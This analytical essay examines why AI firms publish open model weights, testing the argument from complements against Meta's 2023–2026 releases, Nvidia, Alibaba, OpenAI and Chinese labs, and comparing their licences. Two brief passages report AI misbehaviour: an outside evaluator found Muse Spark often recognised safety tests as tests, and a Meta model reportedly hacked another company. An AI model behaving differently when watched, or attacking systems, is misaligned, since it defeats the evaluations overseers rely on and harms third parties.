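All five Chinese developers on the OpenRouter list published competing models, which doesn't look much like firms waiting for each other. If each wanted only the extra demand that any free model creates, it would have had little reason to publish its own. The users, attention and feedback that Interconnects describes are a better explanation, because they go mostly to the firm that publishes. Free-riding probably matters more among chip and cloud companies than among laboratories trying to become known.

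Publishers can also try to charge the free riders. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call frontier models "impure public goods" because somebody has to pay for the computing needed to use them. They compare such a model to a lighthouse funded by fees on ship owners, and point out that it matters who collects the fees. Moonshot is trying to collect fees from hosts through its revenue gate. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found seven companies already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter in late July 2026. If Moonshot can enforce the gate, it will have more reason to publish its next model.

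### Who can still afford to publish at the frontier

A firm that wants to publish a frontier model must also be able to train one. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert writes that the cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions. He expects many companies to publish small models, but fewer and fewer to publish models near the frontier. The chance of a release would fall from 67% to 36% if only two of the original five firms could afford to compete, and to zero if none could.

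Lambert thought that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu would struggle to fund their growth. He thought Nvidia was in the best position to keep publishing models, but he could imagine it stopping for any of three reasons. Its models might compete too well with those of its biggest customers. Those customers might switch to their own chips, which would shrink the profits that pay for Nvidia's models. Or Nvidia might do so well that it kept its chips and its best model for itself.

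Lambert proposes that companies that depend on open models share the cost of building one. Each member might pay a tenth or even a fiftieth of the price of a frontier model, in return for early access or some influence over the design. Each firm would then have a smaller cost to weigh against its gain, but a company that expects the consortium to succeed without it could still stay out and download the result. Lambert says he instinctively expects such a project to fail, because training a model takes so much focus, but he thinks economic pressure will eventually make a consortium inevitable.

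A month later, in *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) gave a reason to expect the Chinese laboratories to last longer. More of the computing for a frontier model goes into research and development than into the final training run, and where all the leading laboratories publish, they can learn from each other's work and may save some of that expense. By September, rising costs had not yet driven out every developer of open models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and according to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September were closed but the next four were open.

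Costs are also a bigger obstacle to publishing frontier models than to publishing a model with any one capability. Matching the best model of 2026 will probably cost much less in a few years, as chips and training methods improve. If nobody could afford to publish at the frontier for a while, the spread of a dangerous capability would therefore be delayed, but more firms could reproduce it as time passed.

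The AI researcher James Betker doubts that even today's releases will continue. In his September 2026 essay *Open Weight Durability*, he writes that he can "all but guarantee" that open models aren't paying for themselves at any company that publishes them. He thinks they exist now because of too much investment in AI, the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else, the prestige of open development, and lax regulation. He believes a Chinese laboratory that overtook Claude and GPT would keep its weights private. He also thinks firms now gain less from the tools that outside developers build around an open model, because those tools work with competing models too.

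Betker offers no accounts to support his claim about profits, though Jamison and Yu's estimate that short-run gains cover less than half the cost of openness is consistent with it. His list of conditions is more useful, because several of them affect every publisher, so a fall in investment or a change in regulation could stop many releases together. He would put more trust in companies that gain from selling hardware, such as Nvidia, which can also ensure that open models run efficiently on its chips. He hopes robot makers will publish models for the same reason.

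An InfoWorld article from August 2026 is more optimistic. *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026) summarises its argument that the supply of open models doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill, because publishers have different commercial reasons for releasing them. Meta wants to avoid depending on another company's platform, as it depended on Apple's for mobile phones. Alibaba wants cloud customers, DeepSeek wants developers and a reputation, and Nvidia wants to sell chips. If one leaves, the others still have reasons to continue. A challenger that takes the lead may stop publishing, but new challengers will then use open models to catch up.

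Events in 2026 partly supported this argument. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April, but Lambert lists major open releases from Zhipu in June and August and from Moonshot in July. Uptime Institute's *Open-weights models fuel appetite for on-premises AI* (2026) reports that Meta returned to open releases in August with a small model for laptops and desktops.

But Betker has a harder test in mind than one company's departure. Alibaba and DeepSeek can have different reasons to publish and still depend on the same government and chip supply. New challengers would also need investors willing to pay for training. If that money became scarce, Nvidia might be the only willing firm that could still afford to train a frontier model, and then there would be no release unless Nvidia chose to make one.

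## Testing the claim on Meta, 2023 to 2026

Meta is a good test of the claim over time because its profit came from advertising throughout, while its release policy kept changing. It published its best models until April 2025, kept the next one closed in April 2026, and by October was publishing one strong model while selling access to a stronger one. Since its complement stayed the same, other terms in the payoff formula must account for the changes.

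| Date | Model | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to April 2025 | Llama to Llama 4 | Published weights |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own apps; API for selected partners |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta's own apps; paid API |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Paid API and coding agent |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published weights |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision yet on the weights |
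| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Paid API and coding agent |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published weights, with a revenue gate |

Meta's advertising business gives it less reason to publish weights than Nvidia's chip business gives Nvidia. Meta gains when a good assistant keeps people on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, but that assistant runs in Meta's own data centres and would work just as well if nobody else could download the model. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that people who download models from Hugging Face aren't doing so as WhatsApp users. G is therefore small, as Jamison and Yu's near-zero estimate for Meta also suggested. Most of the benefit must come from S, the gain from weakening rivals or depending on them less, so a moderate rise in R or P could stop a release.

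### The Llama years

When Meta published Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote a letter calling open-source AI "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He also gave a commercial reason: Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's.

The payoff formula predicts the same decision. With strong models of its own, Meta didn't have to build its apps on a rival's. R was only the profit from a business that Meta hadn't started, though that profit might have been substantial. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, notes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry while its rivals earned more by selling access.

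Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to widespread disappointment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted raising its published benchmark scores by using specialised versions that it never released. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

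At the end of July Zuckerberg published a policy paper on superintelligence, in which he said Meta would have to be careful, for safety reasons, about what it opened. The Decoder also quotes him on "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves." But a company about to spend billions on better models would want to keep the option of selling them even without safety worries. It is unclear from the paper which reason mattered more, because Meta had no finished frontier model to withhold at the time.

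### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, in its own apps on 8 April 2026. Only a few partners could try it through an API, so, as Kahn observes, it was even less available than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for withholding the weights.

The explanation with the most independent support is that Meta finally had a model worth selling. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, gave Muse Spark 52 points on its index of general ability, compared with 18 for the better of the two Llama 4 models. Only three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored higher than Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* interprets the private API as a step towards competing with those companies for business customers.

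The formula's answer for April is less clear than this suggests. Muse Spark trailed three closed models and was ahead of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1, so it was at least close to the position where publishing is most profitable, between the free models and the best closed ones. Meta also wasn't selling access to the public yet, so an analyst who counted only current revenue would have set R near zero and might well have predicted a release. The closure makes sense if R includes the profit Meta expected from later sales, as it should, but it is easy to add expected profit once the decision is known.

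*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) calls the release of Llama 4 "disastrous" and says it drove Zuckerberg to rebuild the whole AI organisation. That rebuild was the main effect of Llama 4's failure, and it explains why Muse Spark was so much better and why Meta needed a return on its spending. It doesn't directly explain why Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed, since a company trying to win back disappointed developers would have had a good reason to publish them.

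Meta gave its safety explanation in May, when Wang said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. In the launch post, Meta had reported results within safe margins for every severe risk it measured, but only "given its deployment context", which was a service Meta controlled. The two statements are compatible because Meta credited the model's refusals to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the service. Publishing the weights would have removed the guardrails and left the safety training easy to undo.

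There is little evidence of a specific danger, however. Meta found that Muse Spark lacked the ability to carry out autonomously the cyberattack and loss-of-control scenarios that Meta tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model recognised tests as tests more often than any other it had observed, which makes good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. Meta decided this was no reason to delay the launch. These findings justify some general caution about publishing the weights, but they don't identify a specific reason to withhold them.

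### Cheap access instead of free weights

Meta opened its first paid API on 9 July with an improved model, Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives the price as $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both stronger models. Zuckerberg said other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins." Meta could use its advertising revenue to subsidise a lower price.

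This price cut complicates the argument from complements, because a firm can follow Spolsky's advice to make the complement cheap by charging a low price as well as by offering a free download. A low price puts pressure on rivals while Meta keeps control of the model and sees how customers use it. The release payoff compares publishing with the firm's best alternative, so whatever Meta can gain from a cheap API no longer counts as a gain from releasing the weights.

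The API also gave Meta some revenue to lose, though probably not much. It was open only to customers in the United States, who had to join a waiting list. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, so Meta couldn't charge much more than the companies hosting that model. Strong Chinese models therefore lower R for Meta. They also lower G, because anything Meta releases adds less to what is already available.

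### The return to open weights in August

On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, again without releasing its weights. Five days later it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a well-equipped laptop, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

Patience thinks such a quick reversal looks like a response to something. But the decision was probably more than five days old. Meta had already distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark and worked with five hardware companies to make it run well on their products. Zuckerberg had also been preparing the public argument for weeks, through the advertising campaign covered in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) on 23 July and through a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, on 28 July.

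Glimmer is an easy case for the formula. Patience argues that Meta was unlikely to win many paying customers for a model of that size because Google, Alibaba and Mistral already offered good ones. He also sees two benefits: Meta doesn't pay for computing when a model runs on someone else's machine, and a model on a personal computer can get at files and calendars that Apple and Google keep from Meta's phone apps. The main drawback for Meta is that it learns nothing about how people use a downloaded copy. It had valued that information enough to offer API customers a steep discount for letting it train on their prompts and the model's answers.

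Zuckerberg presented the change as a matter of principle. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that Meta published with Glimmer, he argues that the greatest danger is a few institutions controlling superintelligence, and that open models help prevent it. To explain the timing, he writes that Meta would resume releasing some models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running." But the unit was already running well enough to launch Muse Spark four months earlier. PPC Land points out that the essay never mentions advertising.

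Competition from China is a more convincing reason for the timing. According to Patience, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had taken a large share of Hugging Face downloads while interest in Llama stalled. Moonshot had also released Kimi K3 in July. If developers build on Alibaba's models, Meta loses the influence that Llama gave it.

In the essay, Zuckerberg also asks Washington for fewer restrictions on training data, legal protection for distillation, no ban on foreign open models and no rules that slow American releases. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasts his position with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. Nolan suggests that open models give Meta "a political argument for user and government support." The July campaign and the detailed requests make lobbying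 a plausible motive, though they don't show how much it mattered.

Safety findings explain the August decision poorly. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay came days after a Meta model hacked another company. If the incident had any effect, it should have made Meta more cautious about giving models away.

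### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, just over nine weeks later. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each token. Using only some of the parameters reduces the computing needed for an answer, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory.

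Meta claimed first place only among American open models. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports Meta's own comparisons. On JobBench, a test of professional tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, about twice the scores of its American open-weight rivals, Thinking Machines' Inkling (31.1) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (27.2). On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese models, including Kimi K3 at 85. On MCP-Atlas, a test of choosing and using software tools, it beat every model Meta listed.

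These results would fit if Meta was thinking about Washington, where having the best American open model helps a company even if a Chinese model writes better code. They would also fit if Meta simply released the best model it was willing to give away.

Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own products for free. The licence's revenue gate applies to companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

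Three days earlier, Meta had launched two better models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, available through its API and its coding agent. Wang called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world," in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). Meta wouldn't tell Fried whether it would publish their weights. Wang later said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

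The formula fits October better than any earlier turn. Muse Wonder was the model for which Meta could charge most, so R was at its highest. Muse Spark 1.2 was ten weeks old, and Meta had launched two better models since. Zuckerberg had written in August that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable," and by that measure 1.2 had lost much of its commercial value. In an invented example, a model earns $50 million a month while it is Meta's best, and its successor takes four-fifths of that business. Publishing the older model then puts only $10 million a month at risk, and the revenue gate can recover some of that from large hosts.

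Safety may still have contributed. But in May Meta had called the original Muse Spark unsuitable for open release, and five months later it published the weights of a more capable successor. Either the safety work in between solved the problem, or Meta changed its view of the risk, or safety was never the main obstacle. If Meta publishes Muse Wonder soon after a better model goes on sale, without new safety work, the commercial explanation will look stronger. The security reason will be easier to believe if Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed long after it has stopped earning much.

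### Whether the safety steps changed the release

Meta took three safety measures when it returned to releasing open weights. The first was to give Muse Spark Open extra safety training, because the weights would be used outside Meta's own services. The public version therefore differs from the one Meta had been selling. The extra training should help with ordinary users, who mostly won't retrain the model, but probably not with anyone determined to undo it.

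The second was an internal risk framework. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the version Meta published in April, defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta said at the time that its standards apply to both open and closed models. By October Meta was using the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and it reported that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release." It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report later, so outsiders had to wait for the full evidence until after the weights were released and could no longer be recalled.

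Zuckerberg's approach to biological risk has a similar problem. He writes in the August essay that misuse has been rare so far and that developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples appear. By then, Meta could not recall the copies of Muse Spark Open that people had already downloaded.

The third measure gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported in August. The essay makes clear that this power goes to the independent directors on the existing board of what Zuckerberg calls "a founder-controlled company." Patience sees this as a meaningful concession but says the real test will be a frontier model. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention any board decision.

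None of these measures visibly stopped a model. The nine-week wait between promise and release could reflect safety work, but Meta may also have needed the time to prepare hosting partners or wanted to launch Muse Wonder first.

### How much one company can prove

Muse Wonder is a second counterexample, after Muse Spark, to the strong version of the claim. The weak version fits the evidence better, because Meta returned to open weights when it had good reason to seek revenue instead. Patience reports that Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was 91% lower than a year earlier and that the company planned to invest at least $130 billion that year. Still, Meta is publishing an older model while selling a better one, so its open weights trail the frontier, and so far others have set the pace of capability diffusion.

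Meta's decisions about releasing weights have followed the quality of its models more closely than the source of its profit. It gave away Llama 4, which few customers would have paid for, and withheld the models that could compete with the leading ones. This agrees with Habibi's finding that firms are less likely to publish models with a larger lead. But Meta also replaced the leaders of its AI work between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and in the summer of 2026 it started a paid service, faced new Chinese competition and began a political campaign, all within a few weeks. With only one company's history, it is impossible to separate the effects of changes that came so close together.

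Meta's record is also too short to yield a rule about timing. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launch, but had not promised the same for its successor. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the company had not decided whether to publish its weights at all.

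## Testing the claim across firms

Comparing firms that earn their money in different ways can show how much the source of a firm's profit matters, which Meta's history can't.

### Running the comparison

An analyst should classify each firm by its main source of profit, write down the release policy that the claim predicts, and only then look up what the firm did. An analyst who starts with the releases will be tempted to find a complement for every firm that released its weights. Nvidia is easy to classify. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia took $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres, and its gross margin was about 75%. Alibaba is harder, because its largest business is online retail, while the complement to its models is cloud computing. Startups such as Moonshot may have no profit, so an analyst has to classify them by what they sell, which is mostly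 access to their models.

The prediction should be about a firm's best model, because nearly every large firm publishes the weights of some model. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) counts Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu among the largest contributors to Hugging Face, alongside Nvidia, Alibaba and Meta. A simple rule is that firms that sell complements publish the weights of their best model, while firms that sell access to their models keep theirs closed. The table applies this rule to eleven firms as of early December 2026.

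| Firm | Main source of profit or income | Prediction for its best model | Latest behaviour | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Publish | Published Nemotron 3 Ultra and promised Nemotron 4 | Good |
| IBM | Software and consulting | Publish | Publishes small Granite models | Good, but far from the frontier |
| Alibaba | Online retail, with a cloud business | Publish | Published Qwen 3.8-Max, then launched Qwen4-Max without weights | Partial |
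| Meta | Advertising | Publish | Published Muse Spark Open while selling the stronger Muse Wonder | Partial |
| Google | Advertising | Publish | Publishes Gemma and keeps its best Gemini models closed | Poor |
| OpenAI | Model access | Keep closed | Published gpt-oss and keeps its best models closed | Good |
| Anthropic | Model access | Keep closed | Sells Claude without publishing weights | Good |
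| Moonshot | Model access | Keep closed | Published Kimi K3 with a revenue gate | Poor |
| MiniMax | Model access | Keep closed | Published M3 with a revenue gate | Poor |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Model access | Keep closed | Published GLM-5.3 with one condition for very large firms | Poor |
| DeepSeek | Model access | Keep closed | Publishes under a permissive licence | Poor |

Only two of the five complement sellers, Nvidia and IBM, publish their best model, compared with four of the six firms that mainly sell access. Even the weak version of the claim predicts that complement sellers would publish more often. The American firms fit that prediction, since two of the four complement sellers publish their best model and neither of the access sellers does. The Chinese firms contradict it, since all four startups mainly sell access and publish their best model, while Alibaba, a complement seller, has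 withheld its flagship.

A firm's competitive position explains more of the table than its source of profit does. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic sell the leading American models, and all four keep their best ones closed, while six of the other seven firms publish weights. This agrees with Habibi's finding that a larger lead makes publication less likely. But it is easy to find a rule that fits after seeing the results, and Kimi K3 fits this one poorly. Moonshot published its weights even though AI World ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at release.

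Eleven firms are too few to establish whether profits from complements drive release. Moving Meta from "partial" to "good", where it belonged in April 2025, would raise the complement sellers' score from two in five to three in five. The four Chinese startups also face the same government, chip shortage and foreign competitors, so their results aren't independent. In Habibi's sample of 86 models, however, large technology companies were more likely to publish, and on that point the sample is better evidence than this table.

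Counting more models doesn't help much either. In September 2026, RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* was tracking 96 models, of which 51% were "open in some fashion". That count treats a model small enough to run on a laptop the same as a frontier one, and it doesn't separate complement sellers from other firms. It does provide a base rate. If about half of all models are open, correctly predicting that a particular firm will release at least one open model is weak evidence for a theory.

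Motives are harder to establish than behaviour, because outsiders must infer them and a firm can have several at once. Nvidia may publish models to sell chips, to learn how to design chips and to please the US government, and each motive would lead to the same release. Outsiders can tell these motives apart only by looking at details such as how strong a model the firm aims for, what its licence forbids and what it does when circumstances change.

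### Nvidia's open-model programme

Nvidia published the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report from employees that the largest model in the Nemotron 4 family would have at least a trillion parameters and could be ready by late autumn. Nvidia didn't confirm the details. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the family's first model, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027.

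Free models could help Nvidia by changing who buys its chips as well as how many it sells. 박 (2026) explains in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* that much of the demand for AI computing comes from a few large companies, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and that some of these large buyers are developing their own chips. A business that can't train a model can adapt a free one, but it then needs computing to run the model. Nvidia would probably prefer a thousand such customers to one large customer with the same total budget, because small customers can't design their own chips. In the payoff formula, the extra sales count toward G, and depending less on a few large buyers adds to S.

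The programme is expensive. 박 cites Nvidia's annual report, which lists about $27 billion in multi-year commitments to cloud providers as of the end of January 2026. Nvidia sells chips to these providers and rents some of those chips back for its own research. Only part of the $27 billion goes to open models, since Nvidia also needs computing for other research. In March, Mistral, Cursor, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition to work together on training data, model design and evaluation. The coalition resembles the consortium that Lambert proposed, except that one chip company leads it.

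In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license the model-building technology of Poolside, an AI startup, and hiring more than 100 of its engineers. Nvidia was also investing $1 billion in Poolside, according to *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), which relays the report. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

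Together, the two deals cost about $20 billion. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would recover that from about $27 billion in extra chip sales, roughly 6% of a year's data-centre revenue at the October 2026 rate. It would need fewer extra sales than that to break even, because it would also own Hugging Face and part of Poolside. A small increase in sales would therefore be enough to cover the cost, but nobody outside the company can tell whether free models have raised its sales by 6% or by much less.

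Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies annual revenue of about $150 million. A buyer interested only in Hugging Face's own profits would need extraordinary growth to justify that price. Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, describes the purchase as a bet that open-source AI will drive Nvidia's growth as its major customers become competitors.

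More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Huang (2026) promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that developers will not need Nvidia's hardware to use the site. The promise costs Nvidia little as long as it dominates the market for AI chips, because most of any additional demand for chips will go to Nvidia anyway. Tying the site to Nvidia's chips might drive developers elsewhere. The sale had not closed by 4 December and still needs regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). It is expected to close in the first half of 2027, the same date given in Tech.eu's earlier *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

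Huang left as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December. On 17 November his temporary replacement, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia remained committed to open models and to its plans for Hugging Face, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026). Huang was the company's best-known advocate of open models, so her statement is some evidence that the policy didn't depend on him, although he was away for less than three weeks.

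Kress also told the analysts that open models were speeding up AI adoption. She pointed out that OpenRouter's weekly token traffic had grown 35-fold in a year and 3.5-fold in three months. But OpenRouter also carries closed models, so its total traffic can't show how much of the growth open models caused or how many chip sales they led to.

Nemotron 3.5 Decision, one of the models Nvidia announced in December, is meant to reduce the computing that AI agents consume. If a model halves the computing per task, chip sales rise only if customers run more than twice as many tasks. Nvidia's strategy depends on use growing faster than efficiency.

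박 reports that Nvidia wants Nemotron 4 to match the best open models and isn't trying to surpass the best closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. This aim suits a chip seller, which gives up little revenue from selling access to such a model and avoids competing with its largest customers. It also means that the firm with the strongest complement isn't trying to set how fast capabilities spread. Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks below the best Chinese open models, so it adds little for anyone willing to use those.

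Tao quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, who calls the Poolside deal a defensive move that Nvidia may stop prioritising once competition eases. Tao writes for *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting American companies as reacting to Chinese success, but the prediction is still a useful test of Nvidia's motive. If Nvidia publishes mainly to sell chips, it will have more reason to publish strong models when Chinese laboratories stop, because customers will no longer have a free alternative. It will have less reason to do so if it publishes mainly to keep American models competitive.

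### Alibaba and other cloud companies

Alibaba gives away some of the world's most popular models. Tao reports that the company disclosed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, ahead of Meta and Alphabet. But according to RedMonk, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence and restricted commercial use of a 2.4-trillion-parameter version. In mid-November 2026 it launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

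Alibaba may still publish Qwen4-Max's weights. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish a model's weights 10 to 14 days after announcing it, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. In early December, Qwen4-Max was only about a week past the usual Chinese interval.

A cloud company can have good reason to release its small models freely and restrict its largest. Suppose Alibaba would get all the hosting business for a closed model but only 30% for a model that anyone may host. At the same profit margin, publishing the weights is more profitable only if it makes the total hosting business more than 3.3 times as large. A chip company with 80% of its market needs growth of only 25%, because it sells to most of the hosts a customer might pick. Alibaba has little hosting business to lose on a small model that customers run on their own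 computers, and the free version can introduce developers to its paid services. The restrictive licence on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version protects the hosting revenue that matters most.

Alibaba may instead have decided that Qwen4-Max was good enough to sell in its own right. It claimed that the model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so R could have risen sharply. Prices may help distinguish the two explanations. A company using the model to fill its data centres would charge little for access and try to sell customers storage and other cloud services with it, whereas one trying to profit from the model itself would charge closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

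Amazon and Microsoft also have large cloud businesses, but RedMonk observes that they have developed models less aggressively than Alibaba and Google. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Because his company sells a complement to models, the claim implies that he should be among the people most interested in free ones. He may well want free models if other companies pay to train them, as the cloud firm did in the earlier worked example.

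### Open models from Google and OpenAI

Google is a harder case for the claim than OpenAI. It has several complements: an advertising business that pays for much of its AI work, a cloud business, and AI chips of its own design. Yet it keeps its most capable models closed, though it publishes Gemma, a family of smaller models distilled from Gemini. As with Meta, the main complement can benefit without a release, since Gemini can improve Google's search engine without anyone else having a copy.

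OpenAI's source of income changed, unlike Meta's, so we can compare its release decisions before and after. RedMonk recounts that OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 in 2019, partly over concerns about spam and offensive output, and published it nine months later. In 2020 it began to sell access to GPT-3 and kept the weights closed. One would expect this change from a firm that was becoming a model seller, though GPT-3 was also more capable, which gave OpenAI more reason for caution.

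gpt-oss doesn't contradict this, because a weak free model takes few customers from a much stronger paid one. Suppose OpenAI earned $10 billion a year from access and gpt-oss took 0.5% of that business. R would be only $50 million, and influence over the tools that developers use could be worth more. So a model seller doesn't need a complement to publish a model that is well below its best. Capabilities can spread this way, but only after they have lost most of their commercial value.

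These companies' public statements are weaker evidence. Google and OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights a day after Nvidia published it, and by the end of the week it had 235 corporate signatories. OpenAI could support other firms' right to publish weights, and oppose a ban that might apply to gpt-oss, without having to release anything.

### Laboratories without a complement

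Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai are the main exceptions to the prediction. RedMonk finds that, apart from rare cases such as Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, and these four firms made many of them.

A shortage of computing power explains part of this. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, and Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and API access to as many customers as it could serve.

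In the payoff formula, a firm loses nothing when another firm serves a customer it would have turned away. Suppose customers would spend $500 million a year on a model, but its developer has only enough chips to earn $200 million. Outside hosts can take the other $300 million without reducing the developer's income, and if they pay it a tenth of their revenue, it gains $30 million. The developer does lose income if competition from the hosts lowers its prices. It also has less reason to publish the weights once it gets more chips.

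American export controls may therefore encourage Chinese laboratories to publish model weights, even as they make the models harder to train. Chan says the controls don't fully explain the strategy but make it more attractive. If he is right, easier access to chips would strengthen Chinese models and give their developers more reason to keep the weights private.

Foreign customers' distrust may also lower R. Tao mentions reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models and run them on local servers. Some American companies would hesitate to send customer data to a service in China, so a Chinese developer loses little revenue from them by publishing its weights. It gains users it could not otherwise reach, and perhaps a reputation that helps it attract investors and staff.

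Public money is another possible explanation. RedMonk describes an $8 billion state investment fund through which China helps support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Such support lowers the cost a firm has to recover and may come with an expectation that it will publish. But Alibaba still withheld Qwen4-Max, so state support evidently doesn't oblige a firm to publish its best model.

Investors may be paying for much of the rest. RedMonk compares the leading AI startups to ventures funded in the hope of enormous future value, and expects investors to question how firms that give their weights away will make money. A startup can release its weights at a loss while it looks for customers, as long as its investors agree, so its releases are less dependable than those of a profitable chip company, as Betker also argued.

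### What the licences suggest about motives

A licence is better evidence of motive than a press release, because its terms affect what a firm can earn. A chip company should want as many hosts as possible to run its model for free, since each host needs chips, while a firm that hopes to earn money from the model itself should want hosts to pay. The table uses Lambert's survey of licences, with RedMonk's additions for Nvidia and the two sizes of Qwen 3.8-Max.

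| Model | Main commercial terms |
|---|---|
| 19 Nvidia models | OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models |
| gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8-Max (27 billion parameters) | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
| DeepSeek models, Xiaomi's MiMo, GLM-5.2 | MIT, a permissive licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for firms above $10 billion |
| Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open | Separate agreement for hosting services above $20 million |
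| MiniMax M3 | Separate agreement above $20 million a year |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (2.4 trillion parameters) | Restrictions on commercial use |

Nvidia's licences fit the argument from complements. The licence restrictions on Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 suggest that Moonshot and MiniMax want to be paid for their models and see releasing the weights partly as a way to find customers. Moonshot also requires the largest products that use Kimi K3 to display its name, which makes sense for a young company that wants to become known. Lambert says such branding terms have rarely worked.

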